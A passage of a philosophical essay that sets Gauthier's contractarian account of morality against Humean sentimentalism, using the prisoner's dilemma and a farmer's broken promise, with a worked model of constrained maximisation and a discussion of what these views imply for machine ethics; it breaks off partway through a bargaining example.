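# Self-interest, feeling and the roots of morality, and what they imply for machine ethics

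## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Moral philosophers disagree about where morality comes from. One tradition runs from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to David Gauthier in the twentieth, and its members think of moral rules as terms that self-interested people would rationally accept from one another. Another runs from David Hume in the eighteenth century to the contemporary philosopher Patricia Churchland. Its members start with feelings such as sympathy, guilt and resentment of bad treatment, and think that moral rules develop around these feelings and the shared life that trains them. The dispute has recently become practical, because engineers now build machines that give moral advice and act on people's behalf. If morality needs feeling, a machine without feelings may lack something that reasoning cannot supply.

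*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts a case from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a fortnight from now. Both will do better if they bring in the two harvests together than if each works alone. The neighbour helps first, because the farmer has promised to return the favour. But the farmer has arranged to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to run into anyone from the district. Gossip won't reach his new home, and he will have no future harvests to worry about. He is indifferent to his neighbour. Why should he stay and help?

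If the farmer asks only which act will make his life go best from now on, he should leave. Gauthier thinks that a farmer who reasons this way is mistaken about his reasons. His neighbour can see what he will do and so never helps him, and both harvest alone. To get help, the farmer must give his word sincerely, which he cannot do if he knows that he will have sufficient reason to break it. He should therefore compare whole courses of action, and the best one open to him includes keeping his word. Gauthier uses "assurance" instead of "promise" because "promise" has moral connotations and he wants to argue about rationality alone.

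A follower of Hume would object earlier in the argument, where Gauthier stipulates the indifference. Most people in the farmer's place would feel bad about going, and the neighbour would feel resentment rather than disappointment at a poor investment. Gauthier accepts that people who care about others, or who care enough about keeping their word, do better in this situation than his farmer. A follower of Immanuel Kant would object that the farmer owes his neighbour a justification the neighbour could accept, and that "I no longer need you" is not one.

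The neighbour at least knows that the farmer has cheated him. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon removes that check by imagining the ring of Gyges, which lets its wearer do wrong unseen. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* summarises his argument, people would most like to wrong others with impunity, and they most fear being wronged without being able to retaliate. They settle for justice as a convention between the two, which the ring's owner would have no need to do.

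### Three positions

Contractarianism is the view that moral norms get their authority from what self-interested agents would rationally agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists Gauthier, Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan as the view's standard modern representatives. A contractarian has to describe people's situation if they reach no agreement, as Hobbes did with his violent state of nature, and what the people themselves are like. They can work out how to achieve their ends, which need not include anyone else's welfare.

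"Self-interested" has a broader meaning here than readers may expect. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), Gauthier counts as an egoist anyone who maximises whatever he values, so long as his values do not simply depend on other people's. He concedes that this definition is very weak. It includes a father who is determined that his daughter will become a doctor, whether or not she wants to.

Contractualism sounds similar but is quite different. Contractualists hold that moral principles must be justifiable to each person as someone whom others owe respect, whatever his bargaining power. The view derives from Kant, and its leading modern figures are John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or interests. Because nobody behind the veil can tell himself apart from anyone else, nobody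 has a basis for bargaining, and one person's choice can stand for everyone's.

Gauthier objects that the choice behind Rawls's veil is the wrong kind. He imagines Jane, who wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian's attendance depends on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, it is a fixed fact that Jane doesn't know, and Gauthier calls her choice parametric. If Brian wants to go only when Jane does, the choice is strategic, because each must guess what the other will choose, and that choice depends on a guess about their own. Rawls's chooser makes a parametric choice. Gauthier's agents know who they are and what they bring, and must deal with others who know it too. They use moral principles to make choices together, whereas Rawls's chooser chooses the principles themselves. One consequence is that a person with nothing to offer has a secure place in Rawls's scheme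 but a doubtful one in Gauthier's.

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy, guilt and resentment. Hume is its classic source. Moral feelings are emotions that mark conduct as right or wrong and move a person to act. A person's conscience is an internalised sense of right and wrong, together with the feelings that enforce it. The label "sentimentalism" covers several claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* treats as logically independent: that emotions explain why people make the moral judgements they do, that such judgements partly consist of emotions, that emotions help to justify moral beliefs, and that moral facts are facts about what merits an emotional response. So a contractarian can agree that guilt causes most people's verdicts about the farmer, because that is a point about psychology and his own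 claim is about morality's authority.

### Where norms came from, what moves people, and why anyone ought to comply

To say that morality is "rooted in" self-interest or feeling conflates three questions. The first is where moral norms came from, the second is what moves people to follow them, and the third is why anyone ought to follow them, even someone who would gain nothing by it. Answers to the first two are explanations, while an answer to the third is a justification.

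William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, separates two senses of "morality". In the empirical sense, it refers to what people observably do and feel, such as judging, blaming and having intuitions about fairness. In the normative sense, it refers to how people ought to live. Whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers is a normative question, and an anthropologist could describe every moral code on earth without answering it. FitzPatrick denies that there is any simple step from the scientific findings to the philosophical conclusions.

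This is why an evolutionary explanation of morality and a contract-based account of it can both be true. Suppose natural selection favoured ancestors who could guide themselves by norms, because groups of such people held together better. Suppose also that rational agents would agree to a rule of returning help. Selection would then explain any twinge of guilt the farmer felt, and the agreement would bear on whether he should act on it. FitzPatrick also separates the capacity for moral judgement from the content of the judgements. The capacity might be an adaptation even if people reach particular judgements by reflection, much as they work out physics. Or the capacity might be a by-product of general intelligence, while evolved emotions still bias people's judgements, for instance towards strict duties to family.

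Contracts can also serve either purpose. Hume made the standard objection to a historical contract, that our ancestors' consent does not bind us. Most contractarians have since treated the agreement as hypothetical, a way of finding out what reason requires. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills instead described implicit or actual contracts among men, and among whites, both to explain how each group came to dominate others and to condemn those agreements.

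The two traditions still conflict in places, though. Some writers have used evolution to argue that ethics is an illusion and others to support particular norms, and Sober (1998) points out in *Evolution and ethics* that nobody can consistently do both. FitzPatrick adds that if people believe in equal human dignity partly because they have grasped a truth, then a biological explanation of that belief is incomplete if it mentions only selection pressures.

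The two sides disagree directly about motive. Contractarians have to solve a compliance problem by explaining why an agent who gained by making an agreement should keep it when he would gain more by breaking it. Jean Hampton, a sympathetic critic, doubted that people who valued one another only for the benefits of cooperation could solve this problem without some natural inclination to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint from Nicholas Southwood, that a contractarian farmer who leaves has reason to be annoyed with himself for acting irrationally but no reason to feel guilty. The encyclopedia replies that concern for others enters through the fair terms of the bargain, and that Kantians face the same charge because they also appeal to the agent's own rationality. This seems to answer only half the complaint, since a man can follow a rule that takes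 his neighbour into account without being concerned for his neighbour.

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, describes two ways of responding to the question "Why should I be moral?" One is to reject the demand that morality be justified by each person's own reasons. The other is to accept that demand and try to show that those reasons favour morality under certain conditions. Gauthier takes the second approach, which makes his project both ambitious and easy to attack.

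### The prisoner's dilemma

The farmer's trouble has a well-known mathematical form. In Steven Kuhn's version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

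Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". With the best result set at 1 and the worst at 0, a convenient set of payoffs is this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 2/3, other 2/3 | You 0, other 1 |
| **You defect** | You 1, other 0 | You 1/3, other 1/3 |

Each column shows a player's payoffs against one of the other player's moves. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2/3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1/3 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better by 1/3 either way, so two players who each pursue the higher payoff end up with 1/3 apiece when they could have had 2/3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing his move alone.

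The dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Their sizes start to matter when a player has to weigh probabilities, such as the chance that a stranger will cooperate. These fractions also fit a trade that Kuhn describes. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. If each values their own cap at 1/3 and the other's at 2/3, then when a cap is handed over, the giver loses 1/3 and the receiver gains 2/3, and the four possible results are those in the table. Kuhn remarks that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome this dilemma or avoid it.

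The harvest differs in one respect, because the farmer moves second and knows his neighbour has already helped him. He still gets 1 by leaving and 2/3 by staying. His neighbour foresees that he will leave and that helping him would yield a payoff of 0, so he declines to help, and each gets 1/3 again.

Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes defectors. With these payoffs, any penalty greater than 1/3 would be enough. Guilt can work the same way, since a farmer does better by staying if guilt would lower his payoff from defecting by more than 1/3. But punishment and guilt both change the payoffs, so the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Mintoff states that in a true prisoner's dilemma, benevolence and enforcement are either absent or too weak to reverse the order of the payoffs. Gauthier wants to keep the payoffs the same and revise the account of what it is rational to do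 given them. That is a much stronger claim than the familiar one that honesty is usually in a person's interest.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, who had read a draft of the report, replied that a long series of games is a different problem from a single game.

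### Machines, and four ways to lack a feeling

Games of this kind brought computers into moral philosophy early. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built simple "moral robots" and entered them in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, where they did better than amoral competitors. In the mid-2000s philosophers and computer scientists began to speak of machine ethics, the study of how machines could recognise moral considerations and act on them, whereas computer ethics had mostly concerned how people use machines. Early researchers in machine ethics distinguished a device whose designers have merely constrained it to behave well from one that works out what to do from ethical principles and can cite them.

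They also distinguished doing the right thing from being responsible for it. A system has moral competence if it produces morally appropriate answers or actions because of the considerations that make them appropriate, rather than by accident or imitation. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. Some of these researchers thought a machine might learn to give due weight to suffering without having emotions, and noted that emotion often leads people to make mistakes.

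Whether they were right depends on what "without emotions" means. Guilt over a broken promise, for example, has several parts. The person consciously experiences the guilt. His body reacts, with a tight stomach and a flushed face. The guilt motivates him to apologise or make amends. Some internal state also keeps his attention on the broken promise, influences his other decisions and fades once he has put things right. Something quite unlike human guilt might serve the same function as this state.

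We can at least imagine a machine having one of these without the others. A machine with no body or experience could still have a state that raises the priority of repairing a broken commitment. Another might identify every wrong correctly and do nothing about it. Contractarian agents clearly need aims of some kind, but nothing in Gauthier's argument requires them to have bodily reactions such as blushing. It is less clear what sentimentalists require. If they mean that judgement needs states that function as guilt and sympathy do, a machine could in principle meet that requirement. But those states would not be enough if sentimentalists mean that judgement needs felt experience or the responses of a living body.

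### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can expose an inconsistency or show that a conclusion needs a premise nobody has defended. It is also the only way to address why anyone ought to comply, since observations of what people do don't yield an "ought" without a normative premise. Formal models can show what is possible. A modeller can prove that cooperation would spread among agents with certain payoffs and ways of copying success, but needs historical evidence to establish whether human ancestors lived under those conditions.

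Studies of animals and infants bear on that history. If creatures that have never negotiated anything console others or prefer helpers, that would suggest that parts of morality are older than bargains, though FitzPatrick would count such feelings as at most a forerunner of moral judgement. Comparing societies can show which norms recur and in what circumstances, but common ancestry, common problems and borrowing can all produce the same pattern.

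People with reduced guilt or sympathy provide a closer test of what feeling contributes. If they judge as others do but behave worse, that would suggest feeling matters more for motive than for judgement. The test is imperfect because they learned their moral vocabulary from people who did have these feelings, and few of them lack feeling altogether. Experiments on ordinary judgement allow tighter control, because a researcher can change one detail of a case and see whether the verdict changes. These experiments show what influences a judgement, but not what it consists of.

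Tests of AI systems share that advantage, and researchers can sometimes also alter a system's internal states directly and see how its conduct changes. But the problem of ancestry is acute here, because language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of it by people who were angry, ashamed or sorry. A model that condemns the farmer may be responding to the broken promise or repeating what such people usually say. Varying the case can help researchers tell which. But even a model that passed every such test and felt nothing would not show whether beings without feeling could have arrived at those judgements on their own.

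## Why a self-interested agent would keep an agreement

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 near the end of the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes asked what life would be like without government. Everyone would be in roughly equal danger, because even the weakest man can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. People would attack one another for gain, for safety and for reputation. Even a peaceable man would have reason to strike first, since he could not tell which of his neighbours was about to attack. Hobbes called this condition a war of all against all, though it need not involve constant fighting. As Mintoff notes, it is enough that everyone knows the others are willing to fight.

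People in the state of nature could escape war if each gave up the right to use force on condition that the others did too. Mintoff treats this choice as a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the right is defection and war results if everyone defects. Unlike Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast, people in the state of nature have nobody to hold them to their agreement.

The problem also appears in larger groups and in peacetime. Gauthier describes ten people, each of whom can pay $5 for something that benefits all ten by $1 apiece. If everyone pays, each gets $10 of benefit for $5. But each person's own $5 brings him only $1 of benefit, so he is $4 better off not paying, however many others pay. Since everyone reasons this way, nobody pays.

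### The Foole

Hobbes thought that reason requires people to keep their covenants, meaning agreements that someone has yet to carry out. He raised an objection to this view through a character called the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. In the passage, which Uzan-Milofsky (2006) quotes in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, the Foole admits that people make covenants and call it injustice to break them. But since reason tells every man to pursue his own good, he wonders whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain is so large that the winner could ignore both other people's insults and their power.

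Hobbes begins his reply by limiting the Foole's question to cases where the other side has already performed, or where some power will make him perform. If neither side has performed and no power exists to compel them, he thinks the covenant is void, because whoever went first would have no assurance that the other would follow. The question does apply to the farmer, because his neighbour has already brought in his harvest for him.

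Hobbes argues that a reckless act is still reckless if it happens to turn out well, so a successful betrayal does not show that betrayal was wise. He adds that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him cannot expect any group to take him in, except by mistake, and he cannot sensibly rely on such mistakes to stay alive.

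This is a good answer to a Foole who announces his opinions, but a weaker one to a Foole who keeps quiet, honours most of his covenants and breaks the odd one when nobody is likely to find out. At best, Hobbes has shown that betrayal is usually a bad bet, not that a man should keep his word when he can expect to gain by breaking it.

Hobbes did not trust people to follow the argument. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote, which is why he relied on a sovereign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean Hampton reads him as having subjects give up even the right to judge their own disputes and defend themselves. That is a lot to give up, but a sufficiently frightening state of nature could make almost any regime seem preferable. Uzan-Milofsky describes Hobbes's answer to the Foole as political, whereas Gauthier wanted a moral answer that gives people a reason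 to keep agreements even when no one is there to enforce them.

### Choosing how to choose

Gauthier did not always believe such an answer existed. After he read a paper on morality and self-interest in Los Angeles in about 1965, the philosopher Howard Sobel sketched a payoff table and told him he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. Two years later Gauthier wrote that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. By his 1983 lecture he had decided this was wrong, and he gave his full argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

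Gauthier starts by giving the egoist his best defence. When two egoists both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated, but Gauthier says this doesn't show that either of them chose badly. Each made the best reply to what the other did, and each can fairly say that he is the victim of the other's choice, not his own. It is a fallacy to infer from "everyone does worse" that "each person is making a mistake".

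The egoist overlooks how a person's way of choosing affects the options he gets. A farmer whose neighbour foresees that he will leave may choose the best option he has, but his options are poor because of the way he chooses. Gauthier therefore asks which disposition would serve a person best, whereas earlier theorists asked which act would.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act with the highest expected payoff for himself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit her more, and defects against everyone else. In the definition Mintoff quotes from *Morals by Agreement*, she considers a joint plan only if she would be no worse off if everyone took part than if everyone acted selfishly, and if everyone's taking part would bring her close to what a rational bargain would give her. She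 then does her part only if she expects to gain by it, given how many others she thinks will do theirs.

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 2/3 each, on the payoffs used earlier. A straightforward maximiser gets 1/3, because no one will cooperate with him. A constrained maximiser who meets him also gets 1/3, because she sees his disposition and defects. She never does worse than him, and she does better whenever she meets another constrained maximiser.

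Gauthier imagines a person who knows that she will face such a situation only once in her life. If she and her partner can read each other, she still does better as a constrained maximiser. His argument therefore doesn't depend on reputation, unlike Hobbes's point about losing one's allies.

People can't see one another's dispositions. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Derek Parfit pointed out that an early version of Gauthier's argument assumed they could. Gauthier then assumed instead that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with reasonable accuracy but not with certainty. This puts them between transparent people, whose dispositions are fully visible, and opaque people, whose dispositions are hidden. Translucent constrained maximisers will sometimes fail to recognise one another and will sometimes be deceived by defectors. Whether constraint still benefits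 them depends on how often each of these happens and how much they stand to gain or lose.

### When constraint pays

As before, exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Let mutual defection be worth u and mutual cooperation u′, with u′ larger than u. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers, and people meet at random. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one fools and exploits her with probability q. Otherwise, both players defect.

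Start with the constrained maximiser. With probability r she meets someone like herself, and with probability p that meeting raises her payoff from u to u′. With probability 1 − r she meets a defector, and with probability q that meeting lowers her payoff from u to 0. Her expected payoff is therefore

u + rp(u′ − u) − (1 − r)qu.

The straightforward maximiser gets u from others like himself. With probability r he meets a constrained maximiser, and with probability q he exploits her and gets 1 where he would otherwise have got u. His expected payoff is

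u + rq(1 − u).

Constraint pays if the first expression is larger than the second. Dividing both sides by rq(u′ − u) and rearranging gives the condition

p/q > (1 − u)/(u′ − u) + [(1 − r)/r] × [u/(u′ − u)].

With u = 1/3 and u′ = 2/3, the right-hand side shrinks to 1 + 1/r. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and fall for a defector 20 per cent of the time, so that p/q is 4. Constraint then pays only if more than a third of the population practise it:

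| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | Constrained maximiser expects | Straightforward maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.367 |
| 1/3 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 0.50 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 0.567 | 0.453 |

The condition requires p to be more than twice q even if almost everyone is constrained. If constrained maximisers recognise one another 80 per cent of the time but defectors fool them 40 per cent of the time, constraint is the worse strategy in any population that contains defectors. The required ratio of p to q rises steeply when cooperation brings only a small gain. If u′ falls from 2/3 to 0.4 and half the population is constrained, p must be more than fifteen times q.

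The row for r = 0.25 is also awkward for Gauthier. A constrained maximiser there expects 0.350, which is more than the 0.333 she would get if nobody cooperated, so by his definition she cooperates. But the straightforward maximisers around her expect 0.367, so she would have done better with their disposition. With these values of p and q, the same thing happens whenever r is between a fifth and a third. Below a fifth, she would expect less than 0.333 from cooperating, so by the same definition she stops. If all constrained maximisers stop, everyone gets 0.333.

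So the argument gives people in a fairly cooperative society a reason to stay cooperative, but it gives no reason to the first convert in a society of Fooles. Gauthier more or less concedes this in his lecture, saying that the actual advantage of constraint depends on how well people can read one another and how many cooperators there are, which are empirical matters. He expects cooperators to work at reading others and at making themselves readable, since they have so much to gain.

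*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) makes two further criticisms of Gauthier. The first concerns an earlier article, in which he inferred that the constrained maximiser does better because she has some chance of reaching agreements and the straightforward maximiser has none. That doesn't follow, because the gains from agreements also have to outweigh the losses from exploitation, as the table shows. The second is that recognition requires more than Gauthier allowed. Even if you can read me, I can't predict that you will respond to my good faith unless I know that you can read me, and without that prediction I have no reason to show any. Each player's skill has to be common knowledge, meaning that both players have the skill, both know that both have it, and so on.

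The same paper also describes how standard maximisers can cooperate if they meet repeatedly and receive some signal of how others have behaved. Each cooperates so long as defecting would make others less likely to cooperate later. The threat that everyone will return to the state of nature deters defection, and a threat that works wastes no resources because it never has to be carried out. This seems a fair reply to Gauthier's claim that external enforcement always wastes resources. But it doesn't answer the original question, because a farmer who is moving to Florida has no future cooperation with his neighbours to lose.

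A constrained maximiser also faces a practical difficulty when she spots a defector. In the two-person game she defects against him, but in a larger group she may be unable to single him out. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids, one of whom suspects a rival of cheating. He cannot take steroids against that rival alone, because everyone runs in the same race. Roads and lighthouses raise the same problem, since a defector who never paid for them can still use them. If excluding defectors takes an organised system, she argues, Gauthier has not gained much over Hobbes, whose sovereign was also an organised system. I would restrict this point to public goods, because many agreements are between two people, either of whom can decline to deal with the other.

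### From having the disposition to acting on it

Suppose constraint has the higher expected benefit, and the farmer has sincerely become a man who keeps his word. His neighbour has helped him bring in the harvest, so he has already had all the benefit he will get from this disposition. Why is it still rational for him to act on it?

Parfit supported this objection with a story in which an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He raves and no longer responds to threats, so the robber has nothing to gain by making them. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it made him rave irrationally. A person can evidently have good reason to make himself act irrationally, so a good reason for acquiring a disposition isn't necessarily a good reason for the acts that express it.

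A sillier case widens the gap between having a reason to acquire a disposition and having a reason to act on it. A millionaire pays a woman a fortune to swallow a pill that will incline her, for one evening, to throw a shoe out of the window whenever a clock strikes. She takes the pill, banks the money and goes home. When the clock strikes, she notices that with some effort she could hold on to her shoe. Surely she should, since she already has the money and would gain nothing by throwing it.

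Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* is to apply the test of rationality first to a person's choice of disposition, which is rational if it maximises her expected payoff. He then counts her later acts as rational because they express a rationally chosen disposition. Taken at face value, this principle implies that the woman should throw her shoes away.

His later idea of comparing whole courses of action handles her case better. The millionaire paid her for swallowing the pill, not for anything she did afterwards, so she could take the money and keep her shoes, and that was her best course. The farmer could not get help and then leave if his neighbour could tell what he intended, because the neighbour would never have helped him. By 1994 Gauthier had also stopped defending carrying out a threat after it had failed. Someone who harms himself by carrying out such a threat ends up worse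 off than if he had never made it, whereas the farmer who stays and helps is still better off than if he and his neighbour had never cooperated.

This narrows the disagreement without ending it. The neighbour is only fairly good at reading people, and by harvest time he has already helped, so the farmer can leave. Gauthier's critics say that reasons for an act depend on its future consequences. Gauthier thinks that anyone who reasons like that will predictably do worse by his own standards, and that this counts against the reasoning. But doing worse on average is a fact about a type of person. It is a good reason to want to be the other type and to raise one's children that way. Someone who accepts all of that can still ask what is wrong with leaving on this occasion, which is the question contractarians had hoped to answer.

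Macintosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, closes the gap differently. He argues that a person in a prisoner's dilemma must come to care more about keeping promises than about spending less time in jail. Once the farmer's concerns have changed in this way, staying is what he most wants to do, and he maximises throughout. Macintosh rejects the charge that such a change would be irrational bad faith. But like guilt or a penalty, the change takes the farmer out of the prisoner's dilemma, and it makes him much more like the man Hume's followers described from the start.

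Gauthier's argument has a further gap when he moves from promises to morality in general. The farmer gave his word to a particular person, but most moral rules do not come from an actual promise. *Morals by Agreement* treats them as terms that people would have accepted in an ideal bargain. Ronald Dworkin objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. If the imagined bargain binds nobody by itself, Gauthier must rely heavily on his argument about dispositions to show that people do better by being ready to keep terms nobody ever offered them. The neighbour's ability to foresee a broken promise is no evidence for that.

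### Faking sincerity

An obvious strategy for the Foole is to pretend to be a constrained maximiser. He would get help from everyone who believed him and repay it only when that suited him.

Gauthier admits that pretending to be a cooperator could sometimes be the best policy, but he denies that anyone has shown, or could show, that it always is. Other people may be too good at detecting the pretence, or the psychological strain of keeping it up may be too great. The best way to get the benefits of being a cooperator may be to become one so thoroughly that the change can't be reversed.

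The formulas show how much this concession weakens his argument. In the population where half the people are constrained, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2 for people in general, an ordinary person who adopts constraint expects 0.433. A talented liar can fool constrained maximisers more often than other defectors can. If he fools more than three in ten of the constrained maximisers he meets, he expects more than 0.433 by remaining a liar, and if he fools half of them, he expects 0.500. The argument for constraint fails for him, although it may be sound for everybody around him. Liars also have as much incentive to get better at lying as cooperators have to get better at detecting lies.

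Gauthier's remark about strain deserves more attention than he gives it in the lecture. Most people find sustained deception tiring, partly because they feel guilty or fear the shame of discovery. An agent without these feelings would escape that strain. He might also be harder to detect, if people recognize deception partly by noticing nervousness and guilt. So Gauthier's claim that honest people and pretenders can be told apart may depend on feelings that he leaves out of his premises.

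### The just person's feelings

Gauthier brings feeling into the later chapters of *Morals by Agreement*, when he returns to Glaucon and the ring of Gyges. Glaucon had claimed that a just man who put on the ring would behave exactly as an unjust man would. In a passage that Uzan-Milofsky quotes, Gauthier answers that Glaucon's "just man" is not truly just. This man sees that he needs to accept certain constraints, but they do not engage his emotions. He has no sense of justice and cannot be moved by justice as such. A truly just person recognises what is just, "finds her feelings engaged by that recognition", and acts accordingly.

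Glaucon's man is a purely economic agent. He could agree with every step of Gauthier's argument and still regard morality as a burden he bears in exchange for other people's cooperation. Once he is invisible, he has no reason to keep bearing it. He lacks an affective capacity for morality, which is the ability to be moved by moral considerations through feeling, and no proof about payoffs can give him that capacity.

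Gauthier addresses his contractarian argument for constraint to an agent that needs no feelings, but he thinks the agent that can be relied on to live by its conclusion has them. These views are consistent, because the argument is meant to justify morality and the feelings explain how people manage to comply with it. However, he had set out to show that people could become moral by reasoning about their interests, and Uzan-Milofsky concludes that rational calculation alone cannot get them to internalise moral rules. The Gyges passage suggests that Gauthier already partly agreed. An agent that cannot choose to acquire these feelings might recognise that constraint would be best for it but be unable to adopt it.

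The ring removes detection and punishment, leaving the just person with a motive that depends on neither. In humans that motive involves emotion, but the passage does not rule out some other state that would hold an agent to its commitments just as firmly, though Gauthier might not have called such an agent just.

### From maximising to optimising

Gauthier eventually gave up the idea that rational people are maximisers, even constrained ones. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier, 2013) begins with two simple interactions that look much alike. In only one of them do maximisers who each choose their own best reply reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Gauthier argues that when best replies don't lead to such an outcome, it is rational to cooperate in bringing about an agreed outcome, on terms set by a social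 contract.

In the prisoner's dilemma, then, staying silent is the rational choice so long as the other prisoner stays silent too. Hurley, in a review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, writes that Gauthier was moved to this view because he had come to find it implausible that people could interact with perfect rationality and still miss out on benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off.

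Gauthier's revision removes the awkward step from disposition to act. He no longer has to explain why a maximiser should do something that fails to maximise, because he now denies that rational acts have to maximise. But his opponent can reject this new starting point. The original argument had force against the Foole because it used the Foole's own idea of reason. If told that rationality consists in seeking mutually beneficial outcomes, the Foole may say that he only ever asked about his own benefit. Gauthier can reply that two people who think as the Foole does will both end up with less, but the Foole can still hope to defect while the other cooperates.

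Hurley also describes a change in Gauthier's view of motives, which is clearest in a comparison with friendship. Friendship benefits only people who are moved by reasons of friendship. Someone who visits a sick friend only for what he can get out of it is not really a friend and misses those benefits. Similarly, Gauthier says, a person who keeps promises purely for his own advantage is not acting morally, and the benefits of a moral life are available only to those who treat the promise itself as a reason and are moved by it. Personal benefit remains one standpoint for assessing the practice of promising, but it is no longer the only source of reasons.

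The comparison is persuasive for some of morality's benefits. Trust between people who know each other well, and the comfort of being trusted, probably depend on their motives. The comparison is less persuasive for the harvest, because the crops still get harvested if the farmer helps because he calculated that he should. His neighbour cares about the farmer's motive mainly because it is the best clue to what the farmer will do. If the neighbour had a better clue, the motive would matter less to him.

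### Agents that can read each other's code

A computer program's code, if its partners can inspect it, could be better evidence of its disposition than tone of voice. In the ideal case p rises to 1 and q falls to 0. A constrained maximiser then expects u + r(u′ − u) and a straightforward one expects u, so the constrained one does better however rare its kind is. If a tenth of the population is constrained, the figures are 0.367 and 0.333. A single constrained program loses nothing before there is another, so the first convert's problem almost disappears.

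Game theorists have described a very simple program of this kind, which compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. No other program can exploit it, but it also defects against every program that would behave the same way but is written differently. Suppose half the population consists of such programs, in ten equally common versions. Each version meets its own copies only one time in twenty and has an expected payoff of 0.350, compared with 0.500 if all the versions recognized one another.

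A more flexible program would try to predict what the other will do, but inspecting the other's code may not be enough. Alan Turing's results on computability imply that no program can correctly predict the behaviour of every other program. Two programs that each try to simulate the other may never finish, because each has to simulate the other's simulation of itself. In a neural network, the "code" that matters is a vast collection of numbers produced by training, and an inspector can copy all of them and still not know how the network will act in a situation it has never met.

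Gauthier's argument also requires inspection to be mutual. If anyone can read a program but it cannot read the people it deals with, defectors can learn exactly how to get its cooperation. Its partners must also be sure that the code they read is the code that is running, and that its owner won't replace it once they have done their part. A neighbour dealing with the farmer's machine would therefore still have to judge whether to trust the farmer.

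A program with a fixed rule doesn't reconsider it later, so the question of whether to act on its disposition hardly arises. A system that can reason about its own instructions, or rewrite them, must decide whether to keep the agreement, as the farmer must after the harvest. Its partners therefore need to know how it will reason at that point as well as what rule it started with.

The program that cooperates with its own copies also counts against Gauthier's late claim about motives. It reliably gets the cooperative payoff of 2/3 without treating a promise as a reason or being moved by anything like fairness. Partners who can verify each other's conduct in advance can gain from cooperation without either having moral motives. People have rarely been able to check one another in this way, which may be why they care so much about each other's motives.

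## What self-interested bargainers would agree to, and whom they leave out

Two programs that can read each other's code can verify that both will keep an agreement, but they still have to settle its terms. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players have only one way to cooperate. Most cooperation can take several forms, and people rank them differently. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, gives the example of factories that all discharge smoke into the air. Each suffers from the others' smoke, and in total this costs them more than clean disposal would. But a factory that suffers little, or for which clean disposal is expensive, will stop only if the others compensate it. Many different sets of payments would leave every factory better off, and the owners will disagree about which to choose.

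### Dividing the gains

Gauthier's solution, minimax relative concession, is easiest to understand with two people. Suppose Anna runs a sawmill on a stream and Ben runs a fish farm further down. Both would gain from building a road together. By varying who pays for what, they can get any payoffs, x for Anna and y for Ben, that satisfy x/60 + y/30 = 1. If they build nothing, each gets 0. Anna can therefore get at most 60 and Ben at most 30, and in each case the other gets 0.

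Gauthier measures a concession as a share of what the person could have gained. If Anna could have gained 60 and accepts 40, she concedes 20, or a third.

| Anna gets | Ben gets | Anna concedes | Ben concedes | Larger concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | nothing | everything | everything |
| 40 | 10 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 15 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
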